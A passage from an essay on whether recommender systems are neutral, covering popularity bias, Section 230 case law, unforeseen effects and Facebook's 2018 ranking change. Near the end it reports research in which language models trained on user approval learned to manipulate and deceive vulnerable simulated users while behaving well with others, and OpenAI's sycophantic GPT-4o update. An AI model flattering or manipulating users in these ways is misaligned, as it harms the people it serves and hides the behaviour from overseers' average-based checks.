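Stinson's *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) argues that recommender systems have biases that would appear even if their designers were fair and their first data accurate. "Bias" here means a systematic error in the statistical sense, which implies no moral fault. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users liked, so it cannot recommend a new item that nobody has rated, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes justify. Popular items collect more ratings, which can make the system recommend them more, so users end up seeing much the same things.

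A rule that looks fair can make an error permanent. In an invented example, a website has one space on its front page and two items that could fill it. Item A appeals to 50% of viewers and item B to 60%, but the engineers do not know this, so they try each item on ten randomly chosen viewers.

| | Viewers | Likes | Estimated appeal | True appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 10 | 4 | 40% | 60% |

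An unlucky start like this is quite common. With ten viewers each, A gets more likes than B about a quarter of the time.

From then on, the system always shows the item with the higher estimate. This rule treats A and B alike, and it would have chosen B if B had done better in the trial. But everyone now sees A, so B's estimate stays at 40% while A's tends to settle near 50%. The system will switch only if A's estimate falls below 40%, and the chance of that ever happening is only about 35%. At the beginning, three viewers in a row who dislike A would be enough, since 5 likes out of 13 is about 38%, but more dislikes are needed as A's likes accumulate. So the system will probably keep showing the worse item forever, and about ten fewer visitors in every hundred will like what they see than if it showed B.

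The error began with misleading early samples, so someone who agrees with LeCun could say that the data are to blame. But the engineers collected those samples fairly, choosing the viewers at random and giving each item the same number. The error lasts because the rule stops collecting the data that would correct it. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* explains that a recommender's training data are no longer a random sample, because its earlier recommendations helped to produce them. The engineers could get better data about B only by changing the algorithm.

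In the example, B loses through bad luck, which hurts its creator but is not discrimination. The moral problem is more serious if the same kinds of people keep losing. Stinson imagines a recommender that favours popular works and so under-recommends those by and for minorities. People who would enjoy these works do not find them, ratings stay low, and poor sales make it harder for their creators to pay for their next work.

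*Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) gives this worry some support. It found that most of the collaborative filtering algorithms it compared recommended books that were more popular, on average, than those the users had been reading. The same algorithms also raised the share of books by American authors, while three others did neither. All the algorithms used the same readers' records, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. An author in a small country might reasonably care which algorithm a bookshop uses, though the extra American books are not a grave injustice and the test does not establish that the readers would have enjoyed other books more.

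Better estimates would not remove every bias of this kind. Suppose item C appeals to 90% of a group that makes up a tenth of the audience, and to nobody else, so that it appeals to 9% of the audience overall. A system that shows everyone the item with the highest average appeal will not show C if another item scores above 9%, even if it estimates C's appeal correctly. Personalisation can help if the system has enough evidence to recognise the people who would like C. Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy is a choice that tends to favour people in the majority, and that it often looks so natural to engineers that nobody defends it.

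She also cites work on clustering, the task of sorting points into groups. One standard method minimizes the total distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. If there is a large, scattered group and a small one far away, the method can put both centres in the large group, because that gives the smallest total. The researchers got a fairer division by changing what the method minimizes, without altering the points. They could use computer-generated data, so the bias did not have to come from a prejudiced person or an unequal society.

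### What exploration repairs and what it costs

The usual remedy for a false early lead is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item other than the current leader to learn about it. Suppose the system shows the trailing item on one visit in ten. After ten more viewers, B will on average have 10 likes out of 20, level with A, and a few more viewers will usually put it ahead. That takes somewhat over a hundred visits to the page.

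Exploration also means that one visitor in ten still sees A once B leads, so about 590 of every thousand visitors like what they see, compared with 600 if everyone saw B. That is still far more than the 500 if the system were stuck on A, and the engineers can reduce the shortfall from 600 by exploring less as evidence builds up.

Real platforms have more new items to test, and most of them may be poor. If a typical new item appealed to 10% of viewers, using one visit in ten to test new items would mean 50 fewer likes per thousand visits. The visitors who see the poor items lose out, while later visitors and new creators get most of the benefit. Some new posts may also be harmful, in which case it is hard to defend testing them on people without checking them first.

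So engineers who set the amount of exploration are trading some people's interests against others', even if they set it to zero. X made such a choice when it wrote code to lift one little-seen post by a little-known author. A rule that promotes new releases, which Stinson discusses as a remedy, is another. These rules deliberately treat new and old items differently, but they can be fairer than a rule that treats every item alike, because they give people a chance to see new items and respond to them.

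Exploration only improves estimates of what the system measures, which may still be a poor proxy for what benefits people.

### The origin of "neutral tools" in American law

American courts use the idea of a neutral tool in their own way. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post, but not for content they create themselves. Judges therefore have to decide when a service has helped to create something unlawful.

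The leading case is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site, made users choose from set answers to questions about the sex, sexual orientation and family status of the roommate they wanted. As the digital-rights group EFF explains, the court decided that the site became something like a co-developer of discriminatory content by requiring these answers, so Section 230 did not protect the questions. The site could have kept its immunity by offering "neutral tools", such as an open box where users could describe the roommate they wanted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) summarised the test as whether a website "materially contributes" to the allegedly illegal content.

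A tool that is neutral in this sense need not be morally neutral. A user could type "no children" into the open box, which would then help to spread the same preference as the questionnaire. The court asked whether the site's design added to the illegality, and it gave different answers for different parts of the website. Someone who thinks every artefact is neutral would not expect the answers to differ. Roommates.com lost its immunity for parts of the site but was found not to have broken the law, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

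In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court described recommender systems in similar terms. After an ISIS gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub, his family accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding and abetting ISIS. All nine justices rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content" and match any content with any user who is more likely to view it (quoted in Carrier Management, 2023). He compared the companies to a telephone company whose customers arrange drug deals by phone, according to WAMC's *U.S. Supreme Court hands social media companies a major victory* (2023).

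The telephone comparison works for the question the court had to answer, which was whether the companies had culpably assisted ISIS. It works less well as a general account of recommendation. A telephone company connects people who have already decided to talk to each other, while a recommender system studies what users do and suggests things they did not look for, which can include harmful ones.

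"Agnostic" here refers to a form of procedural neutrality, in which the algorithms apply the same test to recipes and ISIS videos. An algorithm can be agnostic about the subject of a post and still favour posts that start arguments, as the earlier example of two posts shows. Thomas also limited his description with the phrase "As presented here". Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Social Media Companies* (2023) notes that the court declined to say how Section 230 applies to recommendations. Later courts therefore had to work that out.

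### Ranking as editorial judgment

Companies have also defended their feeds as a form of speech. An editor who puts one letter on the front page and leaves out another expresses a view about what is worth reading, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from overruling that view. Companies argue that platforms do the same when they remove, demote or promote posts. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because a government that could dictate the order of a feed could also push its critics' posts out of sight.

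*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned attempts by Florida and Texas to restrict how platforms moderate posts. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court majority treated content moderation as protected editorial discretion but did not decide whether recommendation feeds are also protected. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the protection would extend to an algorithm that simply presents whatever it predicts each user will like.

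Later that summer, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used the speech argument against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother said TikTok's For You page had recommended a video of it. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, so is a recommendation, and Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech. It revived part of the lawsuit without deciding whether TikTok was liable. It also suggested that TikTok might have had a better defence if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

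A federal judge in San Jose took nearly the opposite view of feeds in August 2026. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had asked Judge Edward Davila to suspend a California law that requires a parent's consent for children to use personalised feeds and sets a default limit of an hour a day. Davila refused because the companies had not shown, at this stage of the case, that their feeds were expressive. They used algorithms to predict what would engage each user, and in his view their decision to rely on "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". Some state judges have reasoned similarly. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, quotes one in North Carolina who thought a reasonable person would see TikTok's feed as reflecting the user's choices and not the company's creative expression.

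Techdirt's Mike Masnick objects that the San Jose ruling protects companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it. He is right that the line is hard to draw, because moving one post up moves others down, and few people see the bottom of a very long feed. Still, the judge's distinction makes some sense, because an engineer who demotes medical hoaxes has a view about hoaxes, while one who ranks by predicted viewing time may have no view about any particular post. But the second engineer has decided that viewing time is what counts, which affects every post in the feed.

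The speech argument is hard to reconcile with a claim of moral neutrality. If a ranking expresses a company's judgment about what deserves attention, we can ask whether the judgment is a good one, as we do with newspapers. The company might reply that only its moderation is expressive and that its ranking just follows users' tastes. That is consistent, but it gives up free-speech protection for the ranking, which is what the California law restricts. Or the company might say that treating all posts alike is its editorial policy. A village noticeboard that displays every notice in order of arrival follows such a policy, which may be admirable. But choosing to treat all notices equally still expresses a value, so the policy doesn't show that the noticeboard is value-free.

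The combination is less awkward in law, because some courts read Section 230 as protecting "traditional editorial functions", so a company can say that it edits and is still immune. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Caitlin Halligan, a judge on New York's highest court, who wrote in November 2026 that this test "does little to answer" whether what modern platforms do counts as such a function.

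If a company fails to show that its algorithm's recommendations are speech, it doesn't follow that the algorithm is neutral. A product can be badly designed without expressing any opinion, as a car's brakes can.

### Lawsuits about design in Los Angeles and Buffalo

In *Taamneh*, the companies benefited from the idea that their algorithms treat all content alike. People suing platforms over addictive design have since used the same idea against them. They argue that if endless scrolling or autoplay harms users whatever they are watching, the lawsuit concerns the company's design rather than anyone's posts, so neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment should block it. According to JOLT Digest, courts have accepted a version of this reasoning when rejecting TikTok's free-speech defences.

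In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

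After the trial, Meta argued that Section 230 should defeat the whole claim because Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since nobody would scroll for hours through blank pages. But slot machines also need payouts to keep people playing, and that doesn't make the timing of the payouts harmless. How long someone stays on an app may depend on both the videos and how the app serves them.

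In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity under Section 230, so more such cases may now reach a jury. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for making it harder for services of every size to end lawsuits early.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered a harder case. In May 2022 a white gunman, Payton Gendron, killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket and wounded three others. Survivors and relatives sued several technology companies, saying that their platforms promoted extreme content, encouraged compulsive use and helped to radicalize him. Gendron had told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate", according to Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022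 Buffalo mass shooting*. In July 2025 a lower appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the lawsuits, holding that both Section 230 and the First Amendment barred them, according to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*.

On 23 November 2026 the Court of Appeals also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, but it gave a different reason for dismissing the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. The majority held that, even if everything in the complaints were true, the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how these companies had designed their platforms, and that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The court dismissed the claims against Discord, 4chan and Amazon, which owns Twitch, under Section 230, because the complaints did not specify what was addictive about those services.

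The majority limited its ruling on causation to the unusual facts, since the features had allegedly harmed the gunman and had not directly harmed the plaintiffs. Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote that a plaintiff could surely allege a sufficient connection between a platform's design and harm to young users' mental health. So the Buffalo ruling does not conflict with the Los Angeles verdict.

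The two cases also differ in how much the harm depends on content. An endless supply of cooking videos could keep a child awake, but it would not have taught Gendron a racist conspiracy theory. Halligan noted that the Buffalo plaintiffs themselves treated content as a necessary link in the causal chain. The argument that a design does harm whatever people watch is therefore much more convincing for Kaley than for the families in Buffalo.

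### What legal liability leaves undecided

Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly accused the companies of having "tortiously designed addictive products", meaning that the design was a legal wrong. Four of the seven judges therefore thought the complaints good enough on that point, but the companies still won. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) had listed whether social media platforms are "products" under product liability law as an issue in the case. The majority found the link to the shooting too weak, so it could rule for the companies without fully answering that question or finding that the feeds were harmless.

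Immunity is an even poorer guide to whether someone has done wrong. A diplomat who injures a pedestrian while driving drunk may be immune from prosecution, but that doesn't make the driving acceptable. Legislators can have good reasons to grant immunity to people who may sometimes deserve blame. Without Section 230, the owner of a small website might have to shut it down because she could not afford to defend a lawsuit over a stranger's comment. The First Amendment protects much cruel or misleading speech because people have reason to fear a government that could punish it.

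The Los Angeles verdict does not refute the strong thesis either. The jury found two companies negligent, which is a judgment about their conduct. Pitt could accept it and say that any bad values belonged to the people at the companies, not to the apps. If the jury was right, the verdict does count against the claim that only users are to blame. But the companies could win their appeals on a point about Section 230 unrelated to whether they treated Kaley well.

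Courts also need rules they can apply to later cases. Halligan worried that liability would have very little limit if a correlation between using social media and committing a harmful act were enough to establish it. That is a sensible reason for a court to disregard weak or indirect contributions to harm. People designing a feed do not have to disregard them, since they can change a ranking rule without first proving that anyone owes damages. Toronto's school boards could have put the following year's pupils in random order whether or not a judge would have found them at fault for using alphabetical order.

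## Consequences that designers do not foresee

The Buffalo ruling depended partly on whether the shooting was a foreseeable consequence of how companies had designed their platforms. Outside the courts, many critics of the neutral-tool view argue that learning systems have effects their designers neither intend nor expect, so judging only how people use them leaves out much of what these systems do.

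### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable effects

An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming at it. A dentist knows that drilling a tooth will hurt, but she does not drill to cause pain. An effect is unforeseen if the people responsible did not expect it, and unforeseeable if they could not have expected it even with reasonable care. A host who serves peanuts without asking about allergies may cause a reaction that he did not foresee but could have.

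People can also foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its particular form. The manager of a swimming pool does not know who will slip this summer, but he knows that people slip on wet tiles. The kind has to be fairly narrow for such foresight to be useful. The manager can buy rougher tiles because he knows that people may slip on wet ones, but he would not know what to change if he knew only that something may go wrong, which is true of every product.

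The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic essay on unanticipated consequences in 1936. *Digital complicity* (2018) explains that Merton separated outcomes that depend on too many forces for anyone to predict from outcomes that people could have predicted if they had found out more. It uses four of the causes he identified to explain how Facebook came to spread propaganda. Facebook's executives were ignorant of the danger, they assumed that what had caused no trouble before would cause none with billions of users, they cared about growth above almost everything else, and their commitment to free speech made them reluctant to intervene. Merton's fifth cause is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Something similar happens when creators learn what a ranking formula rewards and write their posts to suit it.

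None of these explanations automatically excuses the designers. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook vice-president, said in 2017 that he and his colleagues "kind of knew something bad could happen", though they had not imagined the damage he now saw. That is a very general kind of foresight, but if they suspected trouble and did not investigate, they had less excuse for not knowing more.

### Lovelace's objection and two replies

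In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If the same were true of recommender systems, we could trace every effect of a feed back to an instruction that a person gave.

Turing (1950) replied that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people expected otherwise because of a common but false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer may know every rule in a program and still have no idea what the rules will produce together. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number.

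That program was harmless, and nothing in Turing's account suggests that it learned, so unpredictability alone is not a moral problem and is not limited to learning systems. Engineers can also be surprised because they were careless. Turing admitted that some of his surprises came from calculating in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", for instance by assuming that the voltage in one place was the same as in another.

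Turing also imagined asking a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities, for the value of pi. People could not predict whether it would type 3.13 or 3.15, but they could predict that the answer would be close to 3.14. Similarly, designers of a learning system may be able to predict roughly what sort of posts a person will see, but not which ones.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, argued that people should give up the belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It chose moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained, and changed the weights after studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had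 written it, using tactics its author had not foreseen.

Wiener thought that this kind of programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. They might not understand it until after the damage was done. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Similarly, being able to switch a machine off does little good if people don't know that they should.

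Wiener also warned that people may give a machine the wrong goal. If engineers program a bottle factory for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody wants, because the number of bottles is only a proxy for profit. He wrote that people who cannot easily interrupt a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

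The bottle factory and the checkers program can go wrong for different reasons. The factory does exactly what its engineers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. The program plays to win, which is the right aim, but in ways its programmer did not expect. A feed can surprise its designers in both ways at once.

### The argument against judging only uses

Put together, these ideas give an argument against the neutral-tool view:

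1. The neutral-tool view judges a technology's effects by judging the people who choose to use it.
2. This works only if the effects come about through the choices of people who know roughly what will follow.
3. A recommender system's selections come from training and feedback that neither its users nor its designers can trace in detail.
4. So some of its effects do not come about through any such choice.
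5. So judging only the uses leaves something out.

The fourth line does not follow from the third, because people can know roughly what a system will do without being able to trace how it does it. A baker cannot trace what each yeast cell does, but she knows that the dough will rise. The argument therefore needs evidence that designers have been wrong about the general result.

A defender of neutrality may also say that the company is itself a user, since it uses the ranking system to make feeds, and that we can therefore judge what it did. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that only the person viewing the feed is to blame. And if the company's engineers did not know what their objective would lead to, the company's own choice was still poorly informed.

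Morrow's version of the neutrality thesis makes an exception for ignorance, and a defender could count every unforeseen effect as ignorance. This saves the thesis in theory, but it is less help to someone deciding what to do. The usual cure for ignorance is to tell people what they don't know, and no one can warn people about an effect that nobody has discovered. Somebody has to examine the system first, including its ranking objective, the tests that engineers ran before launch and the measurements they took afterwards, none of which is a user's choice.

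The argument leaves the strong thesis untouched, because Pitt could accept all of this and still find only numbers in the code.

#### Thalidomide

One objection is that simple products such as pills, which don't learn from anyone and have no feedback loop, can also have consequences their makers don't foresee. The German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with severely shortened or missing limbs before the firm withdrew it in Germany in late 1961.

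The objection is correct, and it shows that the argument has little to do with learning as such. Anyone who accepts the argument for feeds should accept it for medicines. The women who took thalidomide did not make an informed choice, so judging only their use of the drug would leave out almost everything important.

Learning systems still differ from pills because they can keep changing after someone discovers a harmful effect. The thalidomide molecule has not changed since 1957. Because doctors now know what it does, they can prescribe it for complications of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy. A harmful effect found in a feed was found in the feed as it was during the study. By the time the results are out, the engineers may have changed the weights and retrained the model, and creators may have changed what they post. A single round of testing before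 release is therefore less useful for a feed than for a drug, and continued monitoring is more useful.

#### Effects that nobody intended

The other main objection is that an effect nobody intended cannot be a value in the design. Van de Poel and Kroes look at what designers intended, so on their account the objection may hold for a ranking rule that provokes anger by accident. But an account based on functions can include unintended effects, as the earlier discussion of A/B tests showed.

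But the argument does not depend on settling this. A theatre with one narrow exit is dangerous even if its architect wanted everyone to be safe and never thought about fire. An inspector can judge the building unsafe and close it without deciding whether it embodies indifference to human life. We can likewise judge whether a feed is safe for the people who use it, whatever we say about its values.

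### How the surprises come about

Engineers can make an accurate proxy inaccurate by optimizing for it. Suppose a group of friends writes 100 comments a week, 90 friendly and 10 hostile. A survey would show that comments are a good sign of friendly contact. Engineers then rank posts by how many comments each is likely to get, which moves arguments to the top of the feed. The friends now write 150 comments a week, 75 friendly and 75 hostile. Total comments have risen by half, but friendly comments have fallen. The survey was accurate when it was taken, but the new ranking changed what the friends wrote.

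Designers cannot easily avoid unforeseen consequences by choosing a better objective. Stray and colleagues point out that engineers can know what a system should not promote without knowing what it should. A news recommender should not spread false stories, but that rule leaves millions of true ones to choose from. Engineers have to maximize something, and anything they can measure is likely to be a proxy for what they want to promote.

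Opaque models make the resulting mistakes harder to find. Facebook once had an internal tool that helped employees understand why a particular post ranked where it did. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked document in which an employee laments the tool's loss. But explaining one post's position would not have let anyone predict how a change in the weights would affect politics in Poland.

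Feedback loops can turn a small change into a large one. Turing compared the spread of ideas to an atomic pile, in which the disturbance caused by each arriving neutron either dies away or keeps growing. Anger can spread in the same way. If each angry post prompts an average of r further angry posts, and r is below 1, one post eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) posts, including itself. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20, but an engineer who measured only the direct replies would see a rise of about 6%.

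Ordinary users adapt to ranking too, as professional publishers do. In May 2018 a Facebook employee gave a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The employee argued that ranking had changed the meaning of friendship on the site. In a chronological feed, you have to scroll past every post from a dull or disagreeable friend. A good ranking algorithm hides those posts, so you can accept anyone as a friend without that annoyance. You end up with an audience of near-strangers, and you share less about your own life. According to Cameron and colleagues, other employees disagreed, and the presenter also said that people used the site less whenever the company turned ranking off. Even so, this kind of effect would be very hard to predict from the code, because it depends on how millions of people respond to getting what they seem to want.

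### Whether feeds make people more predictable

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a system built to maximize clicks can learn what people like and show it to them, but can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with more extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case such a system could push users towards extremes even if nobody intended it to.

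An invented example shows how changing a user's views could increase clicks. A user with moderate views clicks on 5 of every 10 posts in a mixed feed. She clicks on only 3 of every 10 partisan posts, but after seeing 20 of them she becomes a partisan and from then on clicks on 8 of every 10.

| Posts shown | Clicks if the feed stays mixed | Clicks if every post is partisan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 |
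| 40 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 |

The partisan feed gets more clicks than the mixed one from the 34th post onwards. Software that maximizes the chance of a click on the next post would keep the feed mixed. If the software instead tried both sequences and counted clicks over a hundred posts, it would choose the partisan one, even though it contained no representation of politics and no engineer had thought about radicalizing anybody.

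Russell's hypothesis therefore holds only if posts can shift people's preferences in this way, the people who change become easier to predict or satisfy, and something in the system rewards results over a long enough period. The third condition is not obviously met, because a ranking model like X's predicts immediate responses to each post and does not plan a sequence of posts.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how a system could meet this condition by accident. They simulated recommenders that learned only to predict the next click. They then added a common training method in which several copies of a model run side by side and altered copies of the best performers replace the worst. This method favoured copies that had made their audience's clicks easier to predict, because those copies tended to score better. Engineers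 who keep whichever version of a feed does best over a month may be selecting similarly, even if the model is trained only to predict the next click.

Two other studies simulated software that learns to maximize rewards over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) applied a simple learning method to simulated readers of political posts. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined whether engineers could estimate how a system would shift users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of simulated users' past behaviour and used it to predict how those users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

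| Simulation | What the researchers built in | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Users whose interests, and chances of coming back, depend on what they see | With selection between copies, more accurate predictions and a larger change in the audience |
| Evans and Kasirzadeh | Users whom political posts can polarise | Software that polarised users early and then catered to their new views |
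| Carroll and colleagues | Users whose preferences move with what they see | Software that shifted preferences when trained for long-run engagement, and did so less when the researchers penalised large shifts |

In every case the strategy emerged from training, but the researchers wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation. The simulations establish that ordinary training methods will exploit a way of changing people if there is one. Only trials with real users can show how far feeds change what people think and want.

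The simulations also weaken the excuse that nobody could have foreseen preference shifts. Since these papers appeared, designers who train recommenders for long-run engagement have had reason to check for them. Carroll and colleagues' penalty also kept much of the engagement in their simulation, so penalizing these shifts need not mean giving up a successful product.

In a newer test, on chatbots rather than feeds, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). The models learned manipulative behaviour, such as encouraging users in harmful choices. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Average results could therefore be worryingly misleading, because 98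 of every 100 test conversations would look fine. The researchers again built the vulnerable users into the simulation, but they did not program the models to single them out.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced the ranking change that Clegg later defended. It favoured what the company called meaningful social interactions (MSI). *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

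Internal documents also point to a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in a training video gave both, saying that the company had an ethical duty to its users and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

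#### How the company chose the weights

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that explains how the company arrived at its formula in just over a month. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The final formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. The company then reduced the points for more distant relationships, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

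A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "So happy for you" would be too short, while "You people make me completely sick" would earn 30 points. If a stranger wrote it, it would still earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as nine likes before any reduction. The engineers were trying to measure effort, but people also put effort into insults.

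Some of the survey's findings were a warning. Metz reports that people found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction, and that many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The company adjusted its weights for relationships and gave a plain reshare fewer points than a comment, but still five times as many as a like. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

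#### What publishers did

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti said that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". This closely resembles the earlier example of two publishers, each of which would have lost out by being the only one to stay calm.

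Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In an April 2019 report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. Spain was also in a crisis over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. According to CNN (2021), Frances Haugen, the former employee who released the documents, told the Senate that the company's own experiments on content producers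 had confirmed the effect. The change probably made public posts angrier, though nobody has shown by how much.

One memo found that material shared by close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than material from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz say that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

#### Who knew, and when

| When | What people at Facebook learned or did | Reported by |
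|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse | Hagey and Horwitz |
| November 2018 | A researcher found that links got more clicks when posts drew negative comments, first for BuzzFeed and then for other publishers | Metz |
| April 2019 | Researchers passed on the parties' complaints, and a data scientist proposed limiting posts reshared from people the viewer does not follow | Hagey and Horwitz |
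| Spring 2020 | Engineers reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries | Hagey and Horwitz |
| September 2020 | Staff announced that the "angry" reaction would soon count for nothing | Metz |
| August 2021 | The company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares of political posts | Hagey and Horwitz |

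Facebook did not intend the harm in January 2018, and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone there expected it. The company said it had run three tests before the launch, using different strengths of the formula on some of its users. Such tests are good at detecting how readers respond but very poor at detecting how publishers will. Suppose that a test gives the new ranking to 1% of users, and that an outraged headline gains a publisher 50% more readers among them but loses it 10% among everyone else. The publisher's total audience falls by about 9%, so it has no reason to write such headlines. After the launch, when everyone has the new ranking, the same headline gains it 50% more readers overall, so the publisher changes its behaviour only once the test is over.

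However, people can anticipate some things that tests cannot detect. Before the launch, Facebook had run experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. So the company knew that feedback changes what people produce. If it had also considered the tone of the new posts, it might have guessed that some publishers would turn to provocation. The engineers could have foreseen only the general kind of harm, but that would have told them what to look for.

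In a November 2018 memo, the researcher compared the feed to fast food and predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" while others would maximize profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing. From then on the company foresaw the general problem, though it still did not intend it, so Morrow's exception for ignorance no longer applies.

Some people inside the company knew more than others, so "Facebook knew" can mislead. Data scientists understood the problem well before anyone made a large change, and we do not know who read every memo. But Zuckerberg did hear about it. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed him on a proposal to extend the reduced boost to other topics. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but said the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

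MSI began as a stand-in for meaningful contact between people. By 2020, employees who argued that it rewarded the wrong kind of contact had to show that their remedy would not lower the MSI score. The managers had started to do what Wiener worried machines would do, which was to pursue an imitation of what people want. Zuckerberg may have had a respectable reason for this requirement, since a fall in MSI could have meant fewer friendly comments as well as fewer hostile ones, and the score did not distinguish between them.

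### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users quickly found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May). In the second, the company said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

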